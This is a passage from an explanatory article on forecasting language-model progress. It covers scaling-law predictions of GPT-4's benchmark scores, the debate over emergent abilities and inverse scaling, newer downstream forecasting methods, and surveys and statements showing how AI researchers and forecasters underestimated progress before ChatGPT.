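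He then put these numbers into Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which gave a loss of 1.87, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3. The whole improvement came from the extra text, which cut the penalty for too little training from 0.25 to 0.12.

Finally, he converted the loss into a benchmark score. He plotted the MMLU scores of five existing models, including GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla, against the losses the formula gave for them, and fitted a straight line to the points. On that line, a 0.01 drop in loss corresponds to a gain of about two percentage points on MMLU. By extending it to GPT-4, he predicted a score of 79.4%, or 78.9% in one version of the post. The record at the time was 75.2%.

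GPT-4 scored 86.4%. McAleese correctly predicted that it would set a record, but his forecast of 79.4% was 7 points too low. The miss looks larger in terms of wrong answers, because he expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the actual 13.6%.

The straight line was one likely source of error. The formula gives GPT-3 and Gopher almost the same loss, but they scored 43.9% and 60.0%. The line misses GPT-3's score by almost 9 points, even though McAleese used that score to draw it. A 7-point miss for a new model is therefore about what he could have expected.

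His guess about compute was also too low. The research group Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly four times as many as he assumed. With that amount of compute, the same formula and line give a score of about 87%, within a point of the real one. The match must be partly luck, because the five points are so scattered. The line also can't hold at much lower losses, since it passes 100% at a loss of about 1.77. Still, the calculation suggests that, of the information OpenAI kept private, McAleese most needed the amount of compute it had used.

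OpenAI's staff knew that figure. They had also trained a series of smaller models by the same method, whereas McAleese had to combine models that several organisations had trained in different ways. But the newest results in his calculation, from Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, came out in March and April 2022, so someone outside OpenAI could have made much the same forecast that spring, before GPT-4 finished training.

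Insiders' public statements did not always help. At an online meetup, Altman had reportedly described GPT-4 as a text-only model that would not be much bigger than GPT-3 and would have a longer context, so it could take in more text at once. McAleese used these details in his predictions. He correctly guessed a limit of 8,192 tokens for the standard version, but wrongly expected that the model could not interpret images. Altman may have been describing a plan that later changed.

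McAleese was much less specific about particular abilities. He thought GPT-4 could be "highly capable at programming" and might gain skills that nobody could easily predict, but he gave no probability for either. He expected loss to fall less than it had between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so he doubted that the improvement would be as large unless new abilities appeared unexpectedly.

*gpt-4 prediction*, a blog post written before the release, gave no numbers because, it argued, nobody could make a more than "trivially informed" forecast of GPT-4's abilities. McAleese's MMLU prediction was better than that. The post did predict, in its title, that GPT-4 would not be very useful, but by launch OpenAI was reporting that its staff used the model to great effect for customer support, sales and programming.

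McAleese could predict GPT-4's MMLU score closely because several organisations had published scores for models of different sizes. For an exam with published scores for only one or two models, he would have had no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI could have tested its own smaller models on any exam, but the method it used to predict HumanEval results would still have failed on questions that those models never answered correctly.

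## Why were average scores easier to predict than particular abilities?

An average smooths out the differences between tasks. The score on a single task can stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply, or fall before it rises. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued that developers could predict a model's loss but not its specific abilities. The paper came out in February 2022, a month before developers got access to GPT-3.5 and nine months before ChatGPT was released.

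### What insiders wrote before the breakthroughs

Several of these researchers had worked on the scaling laws at OpenAI, including Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei. They still expected larger models to do better on average across many tasks, and thought this made investing in them less risky. But they gave three examples of abilities that had appeared abruptly.

GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. On MMLU, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, hardly better than guessing, but the one with 280 billion scored 60%. Google also trained a series of models to write programs, and the share of their programs that worked barely changed as the models grew a hundredfold,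 then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

The Gopher example is weaker evidence of a sudden jump than it looks, because it compares models below 6 billion parameters with one of 280 billion. A steady climb between those sizes would have produced the same two scores. The programming example compares models much closer in size, though 13% is still a low score.

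Ganguli and colleagues explained that any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so the model's score on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely moves. They compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a single day than for a season. Suppose a model could gain 100 abilities, each of which jumps from 0% to 100% at a different amount of compute. Each jump would raise the average score by one point, and a forecaster could extend that trend without knowing which ability came next.

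Averaging makes scores easier to predict only if sudden jumps on different tasks happen at different model sizes. MMLU is an average over 57 subjects, yet Gopher's score on it rose sharply, perhaps because small models struggle with the multiple-choice format in every subject. Averages can also hide important differences. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and warned that the clean trends on broad test sets come from pooling groups of text on which models perform quite differently.

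### The dispute over emergent abilities

Four months after the Anthropic paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. The team worked mostly at Google and included Liam Fedus, who later worked on ChatGPT. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Scores typically stayed near chance up to some amount of training compute, then rose well above chance. For example, writing out intermediate steps improved a model's answers to mathematical word problems only if its training had used more than about 10²³ operations.

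One of their cases shows how flat scores can mislead even a model's developers. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than guessing, even at its largest size. Brown and colleagues suspected that this was because GPT-3 reads text in only one direction, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with the same one-directional design, but with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

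Wei and colleagues cautioned that better data or training can lower these thresholds. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters to begin adding three-digit numbers. But when other researchers trained models to write out their working, this began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. A forecaster would therefore have had to predict new techniques as well as the effects of scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If the model independently gets each token right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Raising accuracy per token from 80% to 95% then raises the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%.

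| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens out of ten | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises, the number of wrong tokens falls at a steady rate, but the share of fully correct answers hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten.

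The same argument connects the jumps to the smooth scaling laws. The loss on a token is −ln(p), so for an answer of L tokens:

share of fully correct answers ≈ e^(−L × loss per token)

In the example, the loss per token falls from 0.22 to 0.05. A steady decline in loss can produce an abrupt rise in the score, and the rise is steeper for longer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real mistakes are not independent, but the formula roughly matched the published curves.

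"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability were a product of how answers were scored. It used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, with models from the GPT-3 and InstructGPT families. When answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, larger models improved steadily instead of suddenly. When the scoring stayed all-or-nothing but many more questions were added, even the smallest models did better than chance.

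They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed for it appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the model's text to match the answer exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the option the model rates most probable is correct. For Google's LaMDA, they replaced the multiple-choice rule with a score based on how much probability the model gave the correct option, and the jumps disappeared. They also made image-recognition networks that improved steadily seem to gain an ability suddenly, by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

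These experiments show that a sudden rise in a score does not imply a sudden change in the model. Someone who had counted wrong digits in 2020 could have seen small models getting better at arithmetic well before they could add reliably. The researchers wrote that large models might still have emergent abilities. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further in an article on the research, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

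That conclusion doesn't follow, partly because users usually need the whole answer to be right. One wrong digit makes an invoice wrong, and one wrong token can stop a program from running. A forecaster who wants to know when a model will become useful has to convert the smooth measure into the share of answers that are fully correct, which magnifies any error in the forecast. For a ten-token answer with independent errors, predicting 90% accuracy per token when the actual figure is 95% means predicting 35% fully correct answers instead of 60%.

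Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection about scoring. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores were still close to chance. That improvement did not show at what size the scores would start to rise. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 partly solved this problem, for tasks that small models sometimes get right.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother scoring measures remove some jumps in ability but not all. Models trained in the same way from different random starting points can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. Even a perfect forecast of their average score would then leave a developer unsure whether the next model would have the ability.

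### When larger models do worse

Smoother scoring also doesn't help prediction if a trend later changes direction. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and had people confirm that the entries' answers were correct. They awarded $5,000 prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. They awarded none of the larger prizes, worth up to $100,000, because no entry showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in the real world.

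In Memo Trap, one of the winning tasks, the model has to write a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models are more likely to end it with "fonder", because they have memorised the saying better.

Hindsight Neglect tests whether a language model can tell if someone was right to take a bet. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins. The correct answer is still no, because the bet loses $46.70 on average. The prompt begins with ten solved examples, in which every good bet won and every bad one lost. A model could answer all ten correctly by checking whether the person won. That shortcut fails on the real questions, where good bets lose and bad ones win.

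Small models answered more or less at random, while larger ones learned the shortcut and did worse than chance. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and was lower still for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got every question right. OpenAI mentioned this reversal in its GPT-4 report. A forecaster who had extended the trend from the earlier models would have predicted that GPT-4 would fail.

Before GPT-4 came out, Google researchers had tested PaLM on the winning tasks and reported that performance eventually improved with size on 7 of the 11, with a particularly strong recovery on Hindsight Neglect. Someone who knew this had good reason to doubt that the downward trend would continue, but could not tell how large a model had to be before the trend reversed.

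McKenzie and colleagues suggest that such reversals happen when a task resembles an easier one. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one by mistake, and the largest do the one they were asked to do. This explanation fits the results afterwards, but it can't be used to predict on which tasks performance will recover. They had GPT-4's results on five other winning tasks. It did well on three, had mixed results on a fourth, and did worse than every GPT-3 model on the fifth, Memo Trap.

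Improving trends can also reverse. In another task, the model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them, such as an order to list the Seven Dwarfs. Models improved up to about 10²¹ operations of training compute, then got worse as they became better at following the commands. The researchers measured performance by loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the reversal.

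### What researchers can predict now

In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts for various abilities before training large models, and hoped that others would do the same. Research has since made some benchmark scores much easier to predict, but they are still harder to predict than loss.

Before the open research project Marin trained the largest model in its recent Delphi series, it registered a forecast of the model's loss. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and was accurate to within 0.2%. The same model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, was harder to predict. It scored 25.9%, but *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard method of extending a curve through smaller models' scores would have predicted about 14%, even with models that used a tenth of the largest model's compute.

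Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

Small differences in method could change the result. Two groups trained models on the same collection of text and tested them on a benchmark of common-sense questions. Scores rose cleanly in one group's experiments but went up and down in the other's, which, among other differences, offered fewer answer choices. The figure of 39% probably understates what is predictable, because Lourie and colleagues counted only tasks that fit a particular simple formula. They classed an S-shaped rise as irregular, even though a more flexible method might predict it.

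At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by training 130 models of their own in a consistent way. They predicted scores directly from compute, without estimating the loss first, and used the formula

−log(Q) = A/Cᵅ

where Q is the accuracy, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted the scores so that guessing counted as zero. The formula closely resembles the one OpenAI used for HumanEval, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms for individual problems and Apple's researchers took the logarithm of the average.

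Across 12 benchmarks, their predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K. The largest model they predicted had 6.7 times the compute of the largest one they fitted, whereas OpenAI's HumanEval forecast covered a factor of 1,000. They also left out results less than five points above guessing because those were too noisy, so their method works best once an ability has begun to appear.

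Distance also mattered in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which reports an attempt to predict how often a 12-billion-parameter model would solve problems on one benchmark. The forecasts were useful only when they drew on models with at least about a hundredth of that model's compute.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the records of many public models. The network predicts a new model's later scores from its results so far. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. The method is useful for a developer deciding whether to continue a training run, but it needs some early scores to work from.

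An ability is hardest to predict when every available model scores close to zero on the task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on the task itself, which made the ability appear at a smaller size. They then varied the amount of extra training and used the pattern to estimate when the ability would appear without it. In some cases, this method worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

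Another approach is to check whether a model can follow a solution it could not have written. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models worked solutions to difficult problems and measured how well they predicted each token. They used the results to rank 18 models on science, mathematics and programming tests. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ranking them by loss on ordinary web text gave only 0.36. Loss was a fairly good guide to ability when researchers compared models trained in similar ways, but these models came from six families and had received different kinds of further training.

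The method that van Adrichem and colleagues published in November 2026 extrapolates the furthest. They made each benchmark easier by giving the models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. Small models that scored almost nothing on the original questions began to get some right. Their scores rose smoothly as the hints revealed more, much as they rose with model size. The researchers fitted one formula to both effects and used it to predict a larger model's score without hints.

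For the Qwen2.5 family, the standard method could use results from only two small models, both of which scored close to zero on a set of competition mathematics problems. It predicted that the largest model would score almost 100%, but the model scored 12%. That forecast was off by 88 points, while the forecast from hints was off by 3. Across all the model families and benchmarks reported, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

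For Delphi, they used a stronger hint, in which another model that could see the solution helped to choose each token. They predicted the largest model's GSM8K score to within 3 points, using only models with at most a thousandth of its compute. In 2022, a forecast like this could have given a developer warning of an ability that its smaller models hardly showed.

These results do not show that the problem is solved. Delphi was the researchers' only series of models designed for studying scale, and its largest model used about 1/200 of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. The researchers also needed several copies of each small model, trained from different random starting points. With one copy of each, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. They chose the form of their equation after looking at results from all the models, including the largest, so the test was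 easier than a forecast registered in advance would have been.

A frontier lab may also find the stronger form of hint difficult to use, because it may not have a better model to provide the help. When the researchers used a helper from the same model family and gave it the solution, the forecasts were poor.

All these methods also need a chosen test whose scores they can predict. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that people can ask a language model for almost anything, so an ability may stay unknown until someone asks for it. A developer with today's methods could have predicted many of GPT-4's exam results more accurately than OpenAI could in 2022, but only for the exams the developer had thought to include.

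## What did AI researchers outside the leading labs expect?

In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, AI researchers expected it to be about three years before a machine could write a good school history essay, and about ten before one could give good answers to factual questions with no settled answer. Surveys from before and after the breakthroughs suggest that most researchers outside the leading labs underestimated language models. By how much is less certain, because it depends on the wording of each question and on who judged whether a machine had succeeded.

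### The survey of mid-2022

AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine learning researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* went to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of these, 738 (17%) replied between 12 June and 3 August 2022. The survey did not exclude staff of the leading labs, who often publish at these conferences, so the sample probably includes some of them.

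The survey listed 32 tasks, and each respondent estimated when AI would be able to do a few of them. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs could build a system to do it within a year. By that definition, everything ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do was already feasible, so the correct estimate for any listed task they could do was zero years. OpenAI had been using GPT-3.5 for months and finished training GPT-4 in the month the survey closed.

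In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the median answers from 2016 and 2022 with what AI had done by 2023, using judges to decide which tasks it had accomplished. The table shows the most relevant tasks, with poker for comparison.

| Task | What counted as success | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Year achieved, by Alexander's scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
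| History essay | High grades in a high-school class, and no plagiarism detected | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Simple Python code | Readable code for an algorithm such as quicksort, a way of sorting lists | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Simple factual questions | Better answers than an expert's, found on the internet | 2021 | 2026 or 2027 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions | The same, for questions such as why lights dim when a microwave starts | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
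| Questions with no settled answer | Good answers to questions such as how safe chiropractors are | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explaining a machine's moves | A short, complete explanation for a layperson, for any computer game that machines play well | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Poker | Good enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |

The verdict on the essay is fairly convincing, because a model writes new sentences and software that looks for copied passages would find little. The verdict on grades is less certain. GPT-4 scored only 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement English language exam, but Planned Obsolescence notes that it did pretty well in college classes.

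The Python task is also strong evidence, because OpenAI's Codex could write such programs a year before the survey. But the full question gave the machine only a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. Codex's training data almost certainly included many copies of quicksort, so anyone who imagined a machine working out the algorithm from the examples was thinking of a harder task.

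The verdict on open-ended questions is more generous, because the task required a machine to find its answers online and beat an expert who also had internet access. ChatGPT could not search the web at launch and sometimes made things up. The verdict on explaining moves is hard to accept at all, since a chatbot in 2022 could not reliably determine why a separate Go program had chosen a move. A stricter judge would probably accept the verdicts on the essay and the code but reject several of the others.

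Alexander counts nine tasks that AI achieved earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none that it achieved later. This count makes the respondents look more biased toward late dates than the evidence supports. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no forecast could yet have proved too early.

The poker and Python answers are more informative because machines had done both tasks before the survey began. Pluribus had beaten professional poker players in 2019, yet the median respondent didn't expect a machine to do so until 2027. Lack of access to unreleased models cannot explain that mistake. Respondents may not have followed progress outside their own specialities, and many worked in areas such as computer vision or robotics.

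Respondents may also have assumed that a survey about the future would not ask about things machines could already do, and so imagined a harder version of the task. Alexander tests this with five tasks that his judges thought ChatGPT was the first to do. Machines could not yet do these tasks when the survey was taken, but respondents still expected them to take four to ten years, much like other difficult tasks. The test is imperfect, because people who read one question too strictly might have read them all that way.

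The forecast date also depends on how the answers are combined. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* puts the 2022 forecast for simple Python code at about 2027, two years later than Alexander's figure. Alexander used the median answer, while 80,000 Hours took its date from a chart by AI Impacts, which fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

These curves start at zero on the day of the survey, so they cannot show that a task is already feasible. Suppose a respondent is nearly sure that AI can do something and puts the chance at 90% within 10 years and 99% within 20. The simplest curve through those points does not reach 50% until three years after the survey. Part of the apparent pessimism about easy tasks therefore comes from the way the curves are fitted.

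### Why the 2016 forecasts look better

The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 seem to have made more accurate forecasts than those who answered in 2022, despite knowing much less. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) estimated that the 2016 group had expected AI to manage about nine of the 32 tasks by early 2023, and judged that it had managed ten.

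Levermore also calculated the researchers' Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or closer by the same factor. Shuffling the dates among the tasks would have worsened it to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks were easier.

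The researchers underestimated AI's progress at writing text and programs, and overestimated its progress at games and robotics. These errors cancelled out, so they got the total about right. They did worst on language models, the part of the field that mattered most in 2022.

Alexander was especially impressed that the 2016 survey's median date for the history essay was 2023, which he scored as exactly right. But the survey's published date, which combines two ways of asking the question, was 2026.

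He has a persuasive explanation for the worse forecasts of 2022. Over the six years between the surveys, the median date for a typical task moved later by three years. Respondents seem to have partly picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as five for a task of medium difficulty, and given much the same number whenever they were asked. As a result, a 2016 forecast of seven years for the essay task looked more prescient than a 2022 forecast of three years.

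A few dates did become much earlier. The median date for proving publishable mathematical theorems moved from 2066 to 2037, and for writing a bestselling novel from 2046 to 2032. Researchers in 2022 had therefore noticed some of the progress since 2016, but they mostly revised the dates that had been furthest away.

### What changed by October 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release. It contacted authors from six publication venues instead of two, offered them $50 each, and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) compares the results with those of the earlier rounds and reports no later one.

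Survey respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 10% and a 50% chance of each.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
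| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the release of GPT-3. It then moved by 13 years in about 14 months. If researchers had roughly expected ChatGPT and GPT-4, they would have had little reason to change a forecast that had been stable for so long.

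The gap between the two milestones is also the clearest evidence of how unreliable the dates are. If machines could outperform people at every task, they could presumably do every occupation too, yet respondents dated the second milestone 69 years after the first. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have brought practical difficulties to mind. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added that people may associate occupations with physical work, or may have been predicting when employers would adopt the machines.

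Small changes in the wording of the question changed the forecasts a lot. Some respondents named the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. That 17-year gap is larger than the shift in forecasts from 2022 to 2023.

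This is a good reason not to take 2047 literally, but it doesn't explain the shift, because both surveys used the same wordings. Even the longer wait of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The change of sample doesn't explain the shift either, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the two original conferences gave almost the same date for every task as those from the four new venues.

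Predicted dates for the 32 shorter-term tasks in both surveys shifted much less. They moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the average change was one year earlier. Forecasts that were already near-term had less room to move earlier, so this average probably understates how much researchers changed their minds about language models.

Forecasts for individual tasks changed unevenly. Among respondents who named the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing a task, the expected wait fell by about five years for answering questions with no settled answer and about six for writing a bestselling novel. For the history essay it fell by only 1.2 years, roughly the time between the surveys. The essay estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that respondents had taken account of GPT-4, which could already write such essays.

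The 2023 forecast for when AI would write simple Python code was stranger still. 80,000 Hours gives the date as 2025, although ChatGPT could already write quicksort for millions of people. Nearly all AI researchers must have known this. Some of the gap comes from the curve-fitting, and some probably from haste. The survey took an estimated median of 16 minutes, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would be able to do every task.

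The revised dates are also only indirect evidence of surprise. The survey did not ask people whether ChatGPT had surprised them, and it did not generally follow the same people from one year to the next. Some researchers may have had no clear expectation beforehand and moved their dates because colleagues and newspapers had started to talk about human-level AI. The shift from 2060 to 2047 is good evidence that the profession had not expected what happened, but weak evidence of which of GPT-4's abilities surprised people.

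### What language researchers thought about scale

Few of the AI Impacts respondents specialised in language, so a survey of people who did is a useful check. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. It analysed answers from 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Of the respondents analysed, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry.

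Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, given as much compute and data as might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. About half thought some important problems would require explicit representations of grammar or meaning based on linguistic theory, and 72% thought the field focused too much on scaling up models.

The 83% who rejected the statement could still have expected an excellent chatbot like ChatGPT within the year, because the statement was extreme. It covered every important problem and ruled out new techniques. The complaint about too much focus on scale is a judgement about priorities, and people who made it were also more likely to think that private companies had too much influence on the field. Some of them may have disliked research that only rich companies could afford, whatever they thought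 it would achieve.

The answers about linguistic structure are more informative. Half of the respondents thought such structure was necessary for some problems. The GPT models that succeeded over the next year learned from text without a hand-built grammar, though they did not solve every problem and so did not refute that view. Still, researchers who held it had less reason to expect so much from simply training a larger model.

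A majority of respondents (57%) also said that large models were a significant step towards AGI, and 73% thought it plausible that automation would change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many seem to have expected dramatic results eventually but doubted that scale alone would produce them. But 30% expected funding and jobs in their field to fall by at least half within ten years.

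Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many of their peers would agree with each statement. On average, they guessed that 47% would agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem, which was 30 points too high and the largest error in the survey. They guessed that 58% would say the field focused too much on scale, when 72% did. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made slightly larger errors on average than those who were only slightly confident.

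Language researchers thought belief in scale was common when it was rare. One likely reason is that enthusiasts were more visible, especially on Twitter, where 37% of respondents had heard about the survey. A researcher who recalls that half the field believed in scaling in 2022 may be accurately remembering a false impression.

The sample was small and heavily American, and it probably overrepresented Twitter users. If Twitter users heard more from enthusiasts than other researchers did, a more representative sample might have been even more sceptical about scale, though it might also have guessed colleagues' views more accurately. The results fit Fu and colleagues' impression that ChatGPT surprised many language researchers.

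### Bengio, Hinton and LeCun

Individual researchers' statements give a better idea of what surprised them, but journalists tend to quote famous researchers. The best known are Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. Only Bengio was clearly outside the large companies, since Hinton worked part-time for Google until May 2023 and LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist.

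In a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, Bengio argued that larger models and datasets would not be enough, and that neural networks needed new methods for slow, deliberate reasoning. Planned Obsolescence reports that in July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap" that systems like ChatGPT represented. He was asking for regulation, which surprising progress helps justify. But his statement fits the doubts he had expressed in 2019, so it is unlikely to be a product of hindsight.

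The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, a long-time AI sceptic, changed his mind more dramatically. In June 2022 he published some of GPT-3's nonsensical answers to nonsensical questions in The Economist, as evidence that the model did not understand its own output. A year later he said he had expected anything like a human mind to be hundreds of years away, and that the speed of progress had "completely caught me off guard".

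Hinton had been impressed by scale much earlier. In June 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, he joked on Twitter that extrapolating its performance suggested the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters. But when he left Google in May 2023, he told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Because he was describing a change in his long-range forecast, his remark is indirect evidence, like the survey's shift to 2047. Google had powerful unreleased language models while he worked there, which suggests that people with access to such models could still be surprised.

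LeCun, by contrast, told reporters in January 2023 that ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques and that several other companies had similar technology. He had a motive to play down ChatGPT, because his employer, Meta, had withdrawn its own model, Galactica, two months before. But he was largely right, and OpenAI's own staff said much the same.

However, LeCun was talking about how the system worked, and most of the surprise was about what it could do. He had made a clearer prediction about that in a podcast in January 2022. He said that no text explains what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". GPT-4 could answer questions like this 14 months later. LeCun had chosen the example as something such models could not learn, although a correct answer does not prove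 that a model understands the physical world, which was his broader concern.

Planned Obsolescence, written by a grantmaker who funds AI research, reports that many less famous academics said in private that the new models surprised them. Several were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning even though they had already used ChatGPT. These conversations are weaker evidence than the surveys, because the academics are anonymous and the author was arguing that experts had been caught by surprise. But they show which abilities surprised researchers, which can't be learned from the change in the surveys' long-range dates.

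## Did forecasters and the public do worse than practitioners?

Skilled forecasters also underestimated language models. When they and AI specialists answered the same questions, the specialists usually came closer, partly because they had read newer papers. Much less is known about the public, because hardly anyone asked ordinary people for predictions about AI with dates attached before ChatGPT came out.

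### Steinhardt's first contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of progress on four benchmarks, including MATH, which his group had released that year. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising* that progress on MATH was much faster than the forecasters had predicted.

The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. In August 2021 they gave probability distributions for the best score any model would reach by 30 June in each of the next four years. The table compares their central forecasts for 2022 with the results.

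| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did reasonably well on video and images, where they were off by two to four points. On MATH and MMLU, the results fell outside the range they had considered 90% likely. They slightly overestimated progress on the altered images, so they were not simply pessimistic about AI.

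Steinhardt thought the forecasters' predictions for the MATH benchmark were too bold. The record in August 2021 was 6.9%, and they expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. He wrote at the time that he was not sure even the top of his own range for 2025 would have included 50%, a score that a model passed in 2022.

He suspects that most researchers would have done even worse, because he thinks he expected faster progress than his typical colleague. When his group released MATH, at least one person told him the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This evidence is weak because it comes from conversations, and nobody seems to have found forecasts of MATH scores that other researchers registered at the time.

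### How Minerva solved half the problems

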